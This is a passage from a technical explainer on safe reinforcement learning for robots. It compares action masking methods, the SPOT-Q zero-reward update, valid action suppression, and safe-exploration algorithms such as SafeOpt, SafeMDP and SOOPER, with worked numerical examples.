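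It is still unclear from experiments which method is best. Krasowski and colleagues compared all three on a simulated pendulum and a simulated drone that moves in a vertical plane. The safeguarded learners never violated the constraints, but the unprotected ones still did after training had converged. On the drone, replacement earned the highest average reward, and small numerical errors sometimes left projection's optimization problem without a solution. But their version of masking could handle only box-shaped permitted sets aligned with the action range. Stolz and colleagues removed that restriction and obtained a different ranking. In the table below, higher is better, and the scales differ between tasks.

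| Method | Reaching a goal past an obstacle | Steadying a planar drone | Walking with limited power |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | −71 | −0.80 | 1 |
| Random replacement | −60 | −0.25 | 235 |
| Ray mask | −20 | −0.26 | 1,942 |

Stolz and colleagues suggest that masking works better than replacement when the permitted set is not too small. The permitted set covered 70% of the action range in the obstacle task, where the ray mask did better than replacement, and 28% in the drone task, where the two performed equally well. The walking result doesn't fit this explanation, since only 8% of actions were permitted, though the permitted set was the same in every state. The unprotected walker scored 1, but each breach of the power limit ended the episode, so it had little chance to practice. When the researchers removed the limit, an unmasked learner did slightly better than the ray mask, almost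 always using actions the limit would have forbidden.

The ray mask requires a convex permitted set, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. If an arm can pass an obstacle on the left or the right but not through the middle, the permitted set may consist of two separate pieces, and the method then does not apply.

Restricting motion to a safe region doesn't necessarily speed up learning. In *Safe-To-Explore State Spaces*, Lundell, Krug and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated arm to reach a point near an obstacle. Their controller prioritized collision avoidance and allowed learned movements only where they didn't interfere with it.

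| Constraints | Trials with a collision | Trials that learned the task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Obstacle avoidance | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Obstacle avoidance, hand confined to a plane | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Obstacle avoidance made exploration safe, but the robot learned only when a further constraint reduced the search from three dimensions to two. This constraint was not needed for safety, but it cut the number of values to learn from 747 to 98.

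### X-Safe

Finding the permitted set is the hard part for an arm with seven joints, because whether the arm hits something depends on all the joint angles together, and no simple formula describes the colliding combinations. *X-Safe* (Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) estimates the set by sampling. The method needs a description of the arm, the positions and sizes of the objects around it, and a physics simulator that can check whether a given combination of joint angles causes a collision.

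X-Safe starts from a small box of joint positions that the arm could reach in one step. It draws 1,024 random positions from the box, adds some around the current position and the proposed next one, and checks them all for collisions. If few enough collide, a statistical test accepts the region. Otherwise, the program searches from each colliding sample back toward the arm's path until it finds a collision-free point. It makes a flat cut there, removing the part of the region beyond it. Then it samples the smaller region and tests again, for up to 12 rounds. Repeated testing gives a region more chances to pass by luck, so the test gets stricter each time. The result is a polytope, a region with flat sides, around the current joint position.

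X-Safe then applies a version of the ray mask that uses the current position as the origin instead of the center of the region. If the polytope reaches the edge of the box in the direction of the proposed movement, X-Safe leaves the movement unchanged. If the polytope ends earlier, X-Safe multiplies the movement by the distance to the polytope's edge divided by the distance to the box's edge. In the one-joint example, the permitted range extends to 0.2 and the full range to 1, so a proposal of 0.6 becomes 0.12 and one of 0.1 becomes 0.02, while −0.5 does not change. The arm keeps its direction but slows down near obstacles, even when the original movement was safe.

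If the region fails all 12 tests, a fallback moves the arm toward the center of the largest ball that fits inside the last polytope, which usually leads away from obstacles. Most earlier safeguards stopped the arm instead.

With the settings in the experiments, the guarantee is that the probability of more than 2% of the polytope's volume being in collision should be at most 0.5%. For a sequence of $n$ movements, the probability that any of the polytopes exceeds the 2% is at most $n$ times 0.5%, or 4% for eight movements. The guarantee does not cover the fallback, and it assumes a quasi-static scene, in which objects may appear or change place between checks but do not keep moving, as a person walking past would.

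A bound on volume also bounds collisions only if the arm is equally likely to move to any point in the polytope. Beaudin and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable because the robot takes only one action from each polytope. But a policy that keeps steering toward an obstacle does not choose points evenly, and the undetected collisions probably lie on the side near the obstacle. The sample size is also a weakness. The paper's formula requires about 2,120 samples per test for a 0.5% failure probability. With 1,024 samples, it gives a failure probability of about 8%.

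The measured collision rates were nonetheless low. In simulation, a trained policy picked a can out of a cluttered bin and dropped it into another in 200 episodes. Beaudin and colleagues compared X-Safe with RAIL, an earlier safeguard that relies on a simplified model of the arm.

| Policy | Success | Time steps in collision |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 73.3% | 31.3% |
| RAIL | 53.2% | 0.8% |
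| X-Safe | 66.4% | 0.04% |

The paper's text gives X-Safe's collision rate as 0.02%, not 0.04%. These rates correspond to roughly 40 to 85 time steps in collision over the 200 episodes, so X-Safe made collisions rare but did not eliminate them. It altered the movement in 54% of time steps, compared with 22.5% for RAIL. The fallback was active in only 4% of steps, but replacing it with a plain stop reduced success to 44% because the arm got stuck near obstacles.

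A trained policy controlled a real arm in a pick-and-place task with an unfamiliar obstacle in the way. The arm hit something in all 25 runs without X-Safe and in none of the 25 runs with it. However, X-Safe lowered the success rate from 52% to 44% and increased the average length of successful runs from 54 to 97 seconds. The remaining failures came from a loop in which the policy moved the arm toward the obstacle and the fallback moved it back. The 25 collision-free runs are strong evidence of an improvement, but they are statistically compatible with a collision rate of up to about 11% per run. In another 20 runs, the researchers estimated the obstacle's position from camera images and enlarged the modeled obstacle by 2 millimeters to allow for error, and the arm again hit nothing. X-Safe would not avoid an obstacle that the camera missed, because the obstacle would be absent from the simulator.

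All these policies were already trained, and Beaudin and colleagues leave training under X-Safe to future work. Much of the method should carry over. The collision checks don't depend on the policy's skill, so they would work just as well on an untrained policy's random movements, and they don't require collecting examples of collisions first. Stolz and colleagues also proved that their ray mask leaves the learning rule of a common class of algorithms unchanged. However, an untrained policy would propose movements into obstacles far more often, so it could spend much of its training in the loop that trapped the trained policy. The designer would also have to specify which contacts the simulator allows, since a robot that may not touch anything can't learn to push or grasp.

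### Masks that learn or fade

Hundt and colleagues designed SPOT's mask by hand but suggest that a robot might learn it instead. X-Safe removes part of the manual work because the same procedure fits different arms, but it handles only collisions that a simulator can check.

A language model can supply a mask when nobody knows exactly which actions are useless. In *CAMEL*, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemini 2.0 to write short programs that control simulated walking robots. The programs were crude, so the learner used them only as a guide. For each joint, CAMEL permits actions within 0.3 of the program's output. For a hopping robot with three joints, each with a range from −1 to 1, this leaves at most 2.7% of the action space. The mask always applies at the start of training, but the probability that it applies falls steadily to zero over the first fifth of training.

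With a four-legged robot, the generated mask worked almost as well as one built from an expert policy. It gave a smaller improvement with the hopper. The model failed to write a usable program for a two-legged walker, and CAMEL did about as well as ordinary learning on that robot. People still had to watch videos of five candidate programs per robot and pick one, because the score alone could be misleading. A hopper that stood still scored about 1,000, while one running the program they chose moved forward but scored 408.

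Fading the mask would also solve the problem of the steel cube. Once the mask is gone, the robot can try the forbidden grasp and find that it works. But a fading mask cannot serve as a safety measure, because it would eventually allow collisions too.

Han, Dastani and Wang (2026), in *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, keep the mask in force but learn part of it. In one of their tasks, a program solves small Sudoku puzzles from images of handwritten digits. People write down the rules, such as that a number may not appear twice in the same row. The program learns to recognize facts in an image, such as that the top left cell contains a 1, and uses them with the rules to work out which moves to mask. In training, it receives labels for whether a move led to a violation, but never the correct reading of an image.

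Across 16 puzzle tasks, between 0.1% and 6.1% of training episodes contained a violation with the mask, compared with 100% on most tasks for a standard learner without one. The written rules also let the program generalize. After training on a single forbidden move, it lowered the probability of four related moves, whereas a learner that only received a penalty lowered the probability of that one move.

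For a robot, the timing of the violations would matter more than their average. They were most frequent at the beginning, when the program could not yet interpret the images and its mask was unreliable. An early violation is harmless in a puzzle but could cause a collision on a robot arm. The method replaces the hand-made link between image and facts, but people still have to know what to forbid. Han and colleagues tested no robots, and they leave cases where the written rules are unknown or wrong to future work.

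## Learning from a blocked action without performing it

An action mask stops the robot from performing an action but doesn't correct the network's Q-value for it. Suppose the network gives a Q-value of 0.8 to grasp A, over bare table, and 0.5 to grasp B, over a cube. The mask blocks A, so the robot performs B, catches the cube and earns a reward of 1. If we ignore later rewards and each update moves a Q-value halfway to its target, B's Q-value rises to 0.75. A's stays at 0.8 because Q-learning corrects a Q-value only after the robot tries the action, and the mask keeps it from trying A.

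The error cannot affect the robot's choices while the mask is on. It cannot affect the learning targets either if the learner masks those too. If someone removed the mask, the error would have an effect again.

SPOT-Q, the learning rule in SPOT, corrects the leftover error with a zero-reward update for A. With the same step size, A's value falls from 0.8 to 0.4 while B's rises to 0.75 as before, so the network learns about both actions even though the robot performed only B.

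### One training step

Hundt and colleagues give SPOT-Q as a short loop that runs for as long as the robot is working. In words, each pass does the following:

1. Draw a stored transition from the replay memory, favoring surprising ones.
2. Compute the ordinary target $y_t = r_t + \gamma Q(s_{t+1}, \pi(s_{t+1}))$, where $\pi(s)$ is the action with the highest Q-value in state $s$, whether the mask permits it or not.
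3. Measure the error between $Q(s_t, a_t)$ and $y_t$ with the Huber loss, which grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones, so that one wild estimate cannot dominate.
4. Find $a_\pi = \pi(s_t)$, the action that the network now ranks highest in the stored state.
5. If the mask blocks $a_\pi$, form a second target from a reward of zero and add a second error to the first.
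6. Adjust the network's weights to reduce the total.

Step 4 uses the network's current weights, not the ones it had when the robot acted. At first the network may give its highest Q-value to a bare spot in the top left corner of a stored picture. Once training has lowered that value, a bare spot elsewhere may have the highest, and the same picture then supplies a new zero-reward example. The robot doesn't have to move to produce these examples. Replay also runs faster than the arm. The training logs in jhu-lcsr's *Releases* (2020), which the Johns Hopkins group published with its code, include an early row-making run without a mask. By the 42,789th action of that run, the program had replayed 118,955 stored transitions, nearly three per action.

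The drawing in step 1 follows prioritized replay, which Tom Schaul and colleagues introduced in 2015. In its common form, the chance of drawing transition $i$ is

$$P(i) = \frac{|\delta_i|^{\alpha}}{\sum_k |\delta_k|^{\alpha}},$$

where $\delta_i$ is the gap between the Q-value and its target, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the gap counts. If one transition has a gap of 0.9 and another a gap of 0.1, the first is nine times as likely to come up when $\alpha$ is 1, three times as likely when $\alpha$ is 0.5, and equally likely when $\alpha$ is 0. The program logs a "surprise value" for each transition it replays, such as 3.52 for one placement.

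This explains why the abstract of the SPOT paper says the framework "prioritizes experiences that reverse earlier progress". The SPOT loop has no special rule for reversals. But if the network predicted that a grasp would be worth 1.5, and the grasp toppled the stack and earned zero, the learner replays that grasp often because the gap between the two values is large. A sound placement that fails by bad luck also produces a large gap, so the learner replays it more often than it happens and may come to undervalue it. Schaul and colleagues counter this by giving frequently drawn transitions less weight in the update, a correction that is not listed in the SPOT loop.

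### Which action receives the zero

Hundt and colleagues describe the zero-reward update in a formula, in pseudocode and in prose, and the three versions are inconsistent. In the prose version, which is the clearest, the learner performs "backpropagation on both the masked action, which has 0 reward", and the permitted action that the robot carries out. Backpropagation computes how each weight should change to reduce an error, so in this version the blocked action gets its own correction.

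In the pseudocode, the second target is

$$y'_t = \gamma Q(s_{t+1}, a_\pi),$$

which has no reward term but keeps a future one. The next line compares this target with $Q(s_t, a_t)$, the Q-value of the action the robot performed, and not with $Q(s_t, a_\pi)$. Taken literally, this pulls the successful grasp toward two targets at once and leaves the blocked grasp alone, except for whatever changes reach it through shared weights.

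The formula gives only one target. When the top-ranked action is blocked, it becomes

$$y_{M,t} = y_t + \gamma Q(s_{t+1}, \pi_M(s_{t+1})) + r_t,$$

where $\pi_M$ picks the best permitted action. Since $y_t$ already contains the reward and a discounted future value, the sum counts both twice, and no zero appears anywhere. The plus sign may have been meant to separate two training examples. The formula also looks for the blocked action in the next state, whereas the pseudocode looks in the current one.

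With grasps A and B, the literal readings produce very different learners. The example again leaves out later rewards, and each error moves a Q-value halfway to its target.

| Rule | Grasp A, blocked | Grasp B, performed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Mask alone | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| SPOT-Q, prose | 0.4 | 0.75 |
| SPOT-Q, literal pseudocode | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| SPOT-Q, literal formula | 0.8 | 1.25 |

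Under the literal pseudocode, the network learns nothing from B's reward of 1, because the targets of 1 and 0 cancel out. If we follow the formula literally instead, the estimated value of B moves toward 2, although B can only yield 1. Neither is a plausible design, and the network learns nothing directly about A from either.

Hundt and colleagues printed the same formula and pseudocode in the journal version, so the discrepancy is not a slip in a draft. The released code partly supports the prose. In the guide to the code, jhu-lcsr's *"Good Robot!" Research*, the commands have one switch named for "common sense", the group's term for the mask's constraints, and another that turns off "common sense backprop". The mask and its training step are therefore separate parts of the program, as the prose implies. The guide does not specify the target for a blocked action, and the published logs show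 only the ordinary target, for example 2.34 + 0.65 × 6.23 = 6.39. In an earlier version of the paper, the learner trains choices outside the permitted set "with an assumed reward of 0". The prose reading is the best supported, so "SPOT-Q" here means a separate update that moves the blocked action's own Q-value toward zero.

An action that earns zero reward can still have a positive Q-learning target. Closing the gripper on bare table changes nothing, so the robot can still do everything it could do before. Ordinary Q-learning would therefore value an empty grasp at $\gamma$ times the best Q-value in the state. If the best is 1.5 and $\gamma$ is 0.65, as in SPOT, the empty grasp is worth 0.98. A target of zero underestimates this value, but it still ranks the empty grasp below the best action, and the wider gap between them protects the ranking against small errors in the network.

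The future term in the pseudocode uses the Q-value of the same blocked grasp in the next picture. If that spot is still bare and the update goes to the blocked action, the Q-value still shrinks toward zero, but more slowly than with a zero target. Grasp A would go from 0.8 to 0.66 and then to 0.54, rather than to 0.4 and then to 0.2. The term causes an error only when the scene changes at that spot. If the robot has just put a cube there, the grasp is now a good one, and the update would add some of its value to the grasp's Q-value in the earlier picture, when the table was bare.

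### What happens without the mask

Suppose someone turns the mask off after the single update in the example. The SPOT-Q learner picks B immediately. The learner trained with a mask alone values A at 0.8 and B at 0.75, so it picks A and closes its gripper on nothing. If its network no longer changes, it may repeat this indefinitely, because an empty grasp leaves the image unchanged and the same image leads to the same choice. If it keeps learning, A's value falls to 0.4 after one failure and the robot switches to B. But a table has many bare spots, and the network may overrate many of them, each of which could take a failed grasp to correct.

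A second success would have hidden the difference, because it raises B to 0.875, above A, even in the learner with a mask alone. That learner's ranking would be right only by luck, though, since no update directly corrects its value for A. It does get some indirect evidence, because the mask permits grasps close to a cube and a few of those miss. The network can generalize from these empty grasps to open table.

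SPOT-Q corrects a blocked action's Q-value only if that action ranks first. Once A's Q-value has dropped to 0.4, below B's, the updates for A stop in that state, and its Q-value may never get near zero. The rule keeps blocked actions from ranking first, which is enough for the robot to choose well from familiar images. But in a new scene with no good grasp, a partly corrected Q-value could still be the highest.

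An experiment is needed to show whether SPOT-Q policies avoid bare table without the mask. We can't tell from the success rates in the real-robot tests of two final models, because the commands that jhu-lcsr logged for those tests have the mask switched on.

### How much the update adds

In the simulated stacking and row-making tests, SPOT-Q completed 99% of trials at an action efficiency of 50%, up from 95% and 37% with the mask alone. But the two learners also used different rewards. Hundt and colleagues trained the mask-only learner with a reward that passes credit back from later steps of the trial, and SPOT-Q with one that scales each reward by current progress. When SPOT-Q used the same reward as the mask-only learner, it completed 97% of trials at an efficiency of 37%. The zero-reward update alone therefore added two percentage points of completion and no efficiency, and with two runs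 per task, that gain could easily be chance.

The earlier version of the paper makes the same kind of comparison for stacking, with 10,000 training actions instead of 20,000 and one reward throughout, but its results support the opposite conclusion.

| Learner | Completed, final paper | Efficiency, final paper | Completed, earlier version | Efficiency, earlier version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 88% | 23% | 97% | 38% |
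| Mask alone | 95% | 37% | 91% | 31% |
| SPOT-Q, same reward | 97% | 37% | 98% | 57% |

In the earlier experiment, the mask alone made the robot worse, but adding the zero-reward update more than made up for the loss. Hundt and colleagues concluded at the time that SPOT-Q was what made it feasible to learn from such hand-written rules. In the final experiment, the mask alone brought nearly all the benefit. In both experiments, the mask and update together beat having neither. The same was true in the earlier row-making test, where efficiency rose from 29% to 57% while completion barely changed, from 92% to 93%. The results conflict on whether the mask or the update contributes more, and there are too few published runs to tell.

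Combining the mask and the update also helped on hardware. Every stacking policy trained in simulation completed all its trials on the real arm, but efficiency was 61% with both and 51% with neither. Simpler tasks left less room for improvement. In the earlier version's test on tightly packed toys, the learner cleared the table in 95% of trials with SPOT-Q and 94% without it.

The method corrects only one blocked action per stored picture, although each picture contains many. If the mask blocks 93% of the pixels, as in the rough illustration with four cubes, there are about 745,000 blocked grasps across 16 angles. Hundt and colleagues tried training on all the masked scores at once, using their sum in one test and their average in the other. In both tests the gradients exploded, meaning that the weight changes grew out of control, and the learner never converged. A sum of that many terms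 would swamp the one action the robot had performed. But an average doesn't grow with the number of pixels, so the number of blocked actions can't be the whole explanation.

All of this concerns speed and reliability, since the mask blocked only harmless empty grasps.

### The lava grid world

Hundt and colleagues tested safety in a small simulated maze. A robot on a grid can move forward or turn, and it has to reach a green square without entering lava. The mask blocks moves into lava. The baseline was Rainbow, a learner that combines several improvements to Q-learning with neural networks. The researchers added the mask, the zero-reward update and the progress-based reward one after another, trained each learner twice for 500,000 actions, and tested each result on 1,000 trials. A trial counted as complete if the robot reached the green square in fewer than 100 actions and stayed out of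 the lava. A planner supplied the ideal routes for the efficiency figures. The last column gives the number of training actions before the learner first passed all 30 trials in a validation set. Each range gives the lower and higher results from the two runs.

| Learner | Trials completed | Efficiency | Training actions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | 10.9–12.2% | 11–12% | More than 500,000 |
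| With mask | 93.9–96.9% | 62–80% | 100,000–145,000 |
| With mask and zero-reward update | 95.0–96.0% | 72–74% | 100,000–125,000 |
| With mask, update and progress reward | 99.8–99.9% | 62–64% | 65,000–75,000 |

The mask brought by far the largest change. The mask alone averaged 95.4%, and SPOT-Q averaged 95.5%. In their text, Hundt and colleagues give 96.9% for the mask alone, but that is the better of two runs, while their figure for SPOT-Q is the average. The SPOT-Q update may have shortened training by about 10,000 actions on average, though the ranges overlap almost entirely. One plausible reason for the small effect is that a robot facing lava has only one blocked action out of three, whereas at the stacking table there are hundreds of thousands of blocked grasps for the network to overrate.

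None of the masked robots entered the lava. Their 185 failures in 6,000 test trials were all timeouts. The mask kept the robots out of the lava by deleting any move into it, whatever their Q-values, so the protection should hold from the first training action. Hundt and colleagues do not report how often plain Rainbow entered lava during training, which would have shown how many accidents the mask prevented.

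The zero-reward update could contribute to safety only if the mask failed or was removed, and the experiment tested neither case. Even then, it is doubtful that the update would protect the robot, because zero is also the reward for turning on the spot. Early in training, when the robot has rarely reached the goal and almost all Q-values are near zero, a move into lava has about the same estimated value as a harmless turn. Exploration would also put the robot at risk, because even with perfect Q-values, a robot that picks a random action one time in ten would step into lava once in every 30 decisions it makes while facing it.

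The zero-reward update does train the network on unsafe moves that the robot never made, as Hundt and colleagues promise. But it only copies into the Q-values what someone already wrote into the mask, such as where the lava was, so the network learns of no new dangers.

### Masks for learners that adjust probabilities

Many robots learn by policy-gradient methods, which have no need to pick the action with the highest Q-value. The network outputs a score $z_a(s)$ for each action, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

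$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{z_a(s)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(s)}}.$$

The robot draws an action at random from these probabilities. If the action turns out better than average, training raises its score and lowers the others, and does the reverse if it turns out worse. To apply a mask, the program leaves the blocked actions out of the sum and sets their probabilities to zero. If three actions have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the mask blocks the first, the other two rise to 0.75 and 0.25.

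If the program masks invalid actions before the softmax, the gradient remains unbiased, so on average the updates still improve the policy that the robot follows, even though it no longer acts on the probabilities its network produced. Shengyi Huang and Santiago Ontañón showed this in 2020, according to *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026). The alternative is to let the robot try invalid actions and punish it for them. Stolz and colleagues report that Huang and Ontañón found masking trained more efficiently than such penalties and scaled better. With penalties, a physical robot also has to perform an invalid action to be punished for it.

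The proof shows that masking does no damage, but it does not explain why learners without masks do so badly. Zabounidis and colleagues identify one cause, which they call valid action suppression. In their example, an agent must walk right along a corridor until it reaches a staircase, then choose "descend". Because "descend" is useless in the corridor, every update there raises the score for "right" and lowers the score for "descend". The network uses the same weights in all states, so these updates also lower the score for "descend" at the staircase, and the agent has almost unlearned the action by the time it first gets there.

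They prove a bound for this effect. Let $n$ be the number of actions, all equally likely at the start, and let $s^*$ be a state the agent hasn't visited, where action $a$ is valid for the first time. After $T$ updates,

$$\pi_T(a \mid s^*) \le \frac{e^{-K_T}}{n},$$

where $K_T$ is the suppression accumulated so far. With 20 actions, "descend" starts at 5%. If $K_T$ has reached 5 when the agent gets to the stairs, the probability is at most 0.034%, or about one in 3,000. The bound depends on two conditions. In every visited state, the invalid action must be worse than some valid one, and the features that the network computes at $s^*$ must overlap with those from the visited states. The proof covers scores that are linear in the features. In deep networks, Zabounidis and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.4 to 0.8 between features of such states throughout training, and in the games Craftax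 and MiniHack they observed the predicted exponential decline.

A common way to keep a policy from narrowing too soon is an entropy bonus, an extra reward for spreading probability across actions. It keeps the suppressed action's probability above zero, but the guaranteed minimum can be tiny. This minimum is $\exp(-r_{\max}/(\beta(1-\gamma)))$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward, $\beta$ the size of the bonus and $\gamma$ the discount factor. With a largest reward of 1, a bonus of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, it is $e^{-100}$. A larger bonus protects the action better but slows learning, because the agent keeps trying useless actions. A mask avoids this tradeoff because it gives "descend" no gradient in the corridor, so no suppression carries over to the stairs.

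SPOT-Q reintroduces some of the pressure that a mask removes, since it deliberately lowers the Q-values of blocked actions through shared weights. The theorem does not apply to it directly, because SPOT picks the action with the highest Q-value instead of sampling from a softmax. A cube also looks quite unlike bare table in the network's height map, but a thin metal washer might not. The mask could permit grasping the washer when thousands of zero-reward updates for bare table had already lowered that grasp's Q-value. The robot could still recover if it tried the permitted grasp at random and succeeded, but with over two million actions to choose from, that could take a long time.

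Masking alone teaches a policy-gradient learner nothing about the blocked action, just as it left the Q-learner's value for grasp A at 0.8. A blocked action produces no gradient, so the network isn't trained to tell a staircase from a corridor, and Zabounidis and colleagues found that policies trained with masks fail when the mask is missing at deployment. Their remedy, like the zero-reward update, teaches the network about blocked actions, but it keeps validity separate from value. In this technique, which they call feasibility classification, a second output of the network learns to predict from the observation which actions are valid. The true mask is still used during training, and the predictions replace it at deployment. This reduced the correlation between features of valid and invalid states from about 0.8 to about 0.4, and agents using predicted masks scored 43.2, compared with 43.9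 for agents using true ones. In SPOT-Q, a low Q-value can mean either that the mask blocks an action or that the action is permitted but worthless. A separate prediction distinguishes the two cases, which matters when the blocked action is dangerous.

Zabounidis and colleagues count an action as valid only if it is both possible and safe, so their classifier could in principle learn to recognize lava. But its training gives the most weight to mistakes that would most change the policy's behavior, regardless of how much harm they would do. A score within 2% of the original could still come from a predicted mask that occasionally permits a disastrous move.

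## Learning where danger lies without going there

The zero-reward update teaches a robot about actions it never performs, but only because someone has already written a rule that identifies which actions fail. Often nobody can write such a rule, so the robot has to learn what is dangerous in some other way. Its own experience can't be enough if it never goes near the danger.

Suppose a cloth covers one corner of the table, and under it there is either solid wood or a hole. As long as the robot stays off the cloth, it collects the same data in both cases, so its learning algorithm behaves the same way. If it would ever put a cube on the cloth when the table is solid, it would also do so when there is a hole, and lose the cube. An algorithm that is safe in both cases must therefore stay off the cloth forever, even if the table is solid. To use that corner safely, the robot must be able to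 rule out the hole without relying on its own visits there.

A robot can learn where danger lies without going there by assuming that nearby places are alike, or by combining a cautious policy with a rough model of the world. It can also learn from recordings of earlier failures or from failures in a simulation. Its safety is limited by how accurate the assumption, model, recordings or simulation is.

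### Growing a safe set from a safe start

SafeOpt, which Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, relies on the assumption that danger builds up gradually, so that a measurement in one place limits how bad things can be nearby. The designer chooses a quantity that measures safety, sets its lowest acceptable value $h$, and provides at least one safe setting to start from. The designer also puts a limit $L$ on how much the quantity can change over a given distance. The learner then enlarges its safe set, the settings it can certify as acceptable, one measurement at a time. In the form given in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, a setting $s$ joins the safe set if the set already contains a setting $s'$ with

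$$l(s') - L\,d(s,s') \ge h,$$

where $l(s')$ is the lowest plausible value at $s'$, given the measurements so far, and $d(s,s')$ is the distance between the two settings.

Suppose an arm carries an open cup of water, and an engineer wants to learn how fast it can safely go. The smallest gap between the water and the rim during a trip must be at least 10 millimeters. The engineer knows that 10 centimeters per second is safe and assumes that changing the speed by 10 centimeters per second changes this gap by at most 5 millimeters.

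| Speed tested (cm/s) | Plausible gap (mm) | Worst case at the next higher speeds (mm) | Newly certified speeds (cm/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28 to 32 | 23, 18, 13, 8 | 20, 30, 40 |
| 40 | 18 to 22 | 13, 8 | 50 |
| 50 | 14 to 18 | 9 | None |
| 50, repeated | 15.2 to 16.8 | 10.2 | 60 |
| 60 | 11 to 13 | 6 | None |

After the first test, the arm can skip 20 and 30 and go straight to 40, because even the worst case there leaves 13 millimeters. The first test at 50 does not certify 60. But 60 would be safe if the gap at 50 were 18 millimeters, the top of the plausible range, so the learner repeats the test to get a more accurate figure. At 60, even a gap at the top of the range would guarantee only 8 millimeters at 70, so no further test at 60 could certify 70. The search ends there, even if the gap at 70 would have been a safe 11 millimeters.

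The example uses only the measurement errors. SafeOpt tracks the plausible values with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also uses measurements at neighboring settings to estimate the value at each setting.

SafeOpt can jump to any setting certified as safe, which suits tuning a controller, but a rover has to drive through the places in between. SafeMDP, the algorithm in the 2016 paper, therefore also requires a safe route to each new state and back. Among the states whose measurement could enlarge the certified set, it picks the most uncertain one and sends the robot there by the shortest safe path. With high probability, the robot never enters an unsafe state, and SafeMDP eventually certifies every state the robot could safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy. It does not explore safe areas that the robot could reach only by crossing unsafe states.

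This method depends on the choice of $L$. Water in a cup sloshes most when the motion matches its natural rhythm, and if that happened at 40 centimeters per second, the gap might be zero. The learner would then spill the water on its second test, at a speed it had certified as safe. If the engineer instead chose a more cautious limit, allowing for a change of 20 millimeters per step, the first test would guarantee a gap of only 8 millimeters at the next speed, and the learner could never leave its starting point.

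Some quantities have no right limit. For example, the height of a stack stays the same as the top cube moves off center, then drops suddenly. The 2016 paper gives a discontinuous safety quantity as an example of a case where nobody can guarantee safety without further knowledge. For stacking, a designer would need a quantity that changes before the cube falls, such as the distance between its center of mass and the edge of the cube below.

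SafeMDP also assumes that every move ends where the robot intended. A rover that aims for a safe patch of sand beside a crater may skid into the crater. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to moves with random outcomes. The robot accounts for where it might end up, both on the way out and on the way back. The paper applies the same idea to pushing unknown objects, whose motion is hard to predict. The robot must still know the probability of each outcome in advance and start in a region where it always has an action that is certain to be safe.

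### A cautious policy and an uncertain model

SOOPER, by Wendl and colleagues, starts from a whole policy instead of a safe setting. This policy, which can come from a simulator or stored data, may be slow and earn little reward, but it stays within the cost budget. It serves as the fallback while SOOPER learns a bolder one. SOOPER also learns a model of how the robot moves, in practice a group of neural networks, and treats the model as uncertain where their predictions differ.

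At each step, the bold policy proposes an action $a_t$. The robot performs it only if

$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t Q_c(s_t,a_t) < d,$$

where $c_{<t}$ is the discounted cost so far and $d$ is the budget. $Q_c$ is a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the robot takes this one action and then follows the fallback policy, and the factor $\gamma^t$ discounts it to the start of the episode. If the sum reaches the budget, the fallback policy chooses the action instead.

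Suppose the budget is 10 and the cost so far is 6. If the discounted estimate is 3, the total is 9 and the robot performs the proposed action. If the estimate is 5, the total is 11 and the robot switches to the fallback policy. Its final cost may not be 11, because 11 was the estimated total for the rejected action.

The estimate is pessimistic because SOOPER adds a penalty to the predicted cost wherever the model is uncertain. The 5 might consist of 2 for expected collisions and 3 for uncertainty. As the robot collects data from similar situations, the penalty might shrink to 1, and the same action would pass with a total of 9. The range of permitted behavior therefore grows, much as SafeOpt's safe set does.

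The bold policy trains inside the model, where crashes do no damage. Whenever it proposes an action that would trigger the fallback policy, the simulated episode ends, and the bold policy receives a cautious estimate of the reward the fallback policy would have collected from there. Suppose one route collects a reward of 1 before it triggers the fallback policy, which would collect another 4. That route is worth 5, so a route that collects 7 without triggering the fallback policy is better. Ordinary reinforcement learning can maximize this total without a separate constraint.

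The bold policy also receives an optimism bonus for visiting situations where the model is uncertain. Without this bonus, the robot might never collect the data needed to show that a better route is safe.

The safety proof rests on four assumptions:

1. Random disturbances follow a bell curve around zero and are independent from one step to the next.
2. A small change in state or action causes only a limited change in the next state, the reward and the cost, and the designer knows these limits.
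3. The robot's dynamics are regular enough to predict from limited data, by a mathematical measure with a known bound.
4. The fallback policy stays within the budget under every model that is consistent with the prior knowledge.

The true dynamics must also, with high probability, lie within the model's range of uncertainty. Wendl and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode.

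SOOPER therefore still needs smoothness as well as a safe policy. Collisions fit the smoothness assumption poorly, since a car's speed changes abruptly when it hits something. There is also no proof that the neural networks' range of uncertainty contains the truth, although Wendl and colleagues found it reliable in practice.

In five simulated tasks, SOOPER started with a fallback policy trained under altered dynamics, then learned under the true ones. It stayed within the budget throughout training on all five tasks, and on each it did at least as well as any rival that also kept to the budget. It also learned to swing up a pole from small grayscale images and, in a simulated navigation task, improved on a policy trained from two million stored transitions, again within the budget.

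The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that received commands 60 times a second and had to reach a goal behind three tires. The fallback policy came from a physics simulator that did not match the real car exactly, and both the steering and the position measurements were delayed. In five training runs, the car learned to earn roughly twice the fallback policy's reward while satisfying the constraint throughout. This is direct evidence of safety during learning on a real machine. But the constraint limits average cost, and the results are averages over the five runs, so they don't show that the car never touched a tire.

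Vignola and colleagues, some of whom also worked on SOOPER, consider such uncertainty penalties too conservative and exploration bonuses hard to tune. They instead draw several complete models that fit the data and require the policy to stay within the budget in every one. If a route would use 4, 4, 5 and 12 units in four such models and the budget is 10, the robot may not take it. The robot explores deliberately only when the policy with the highest predicted reward would not collect enough information.

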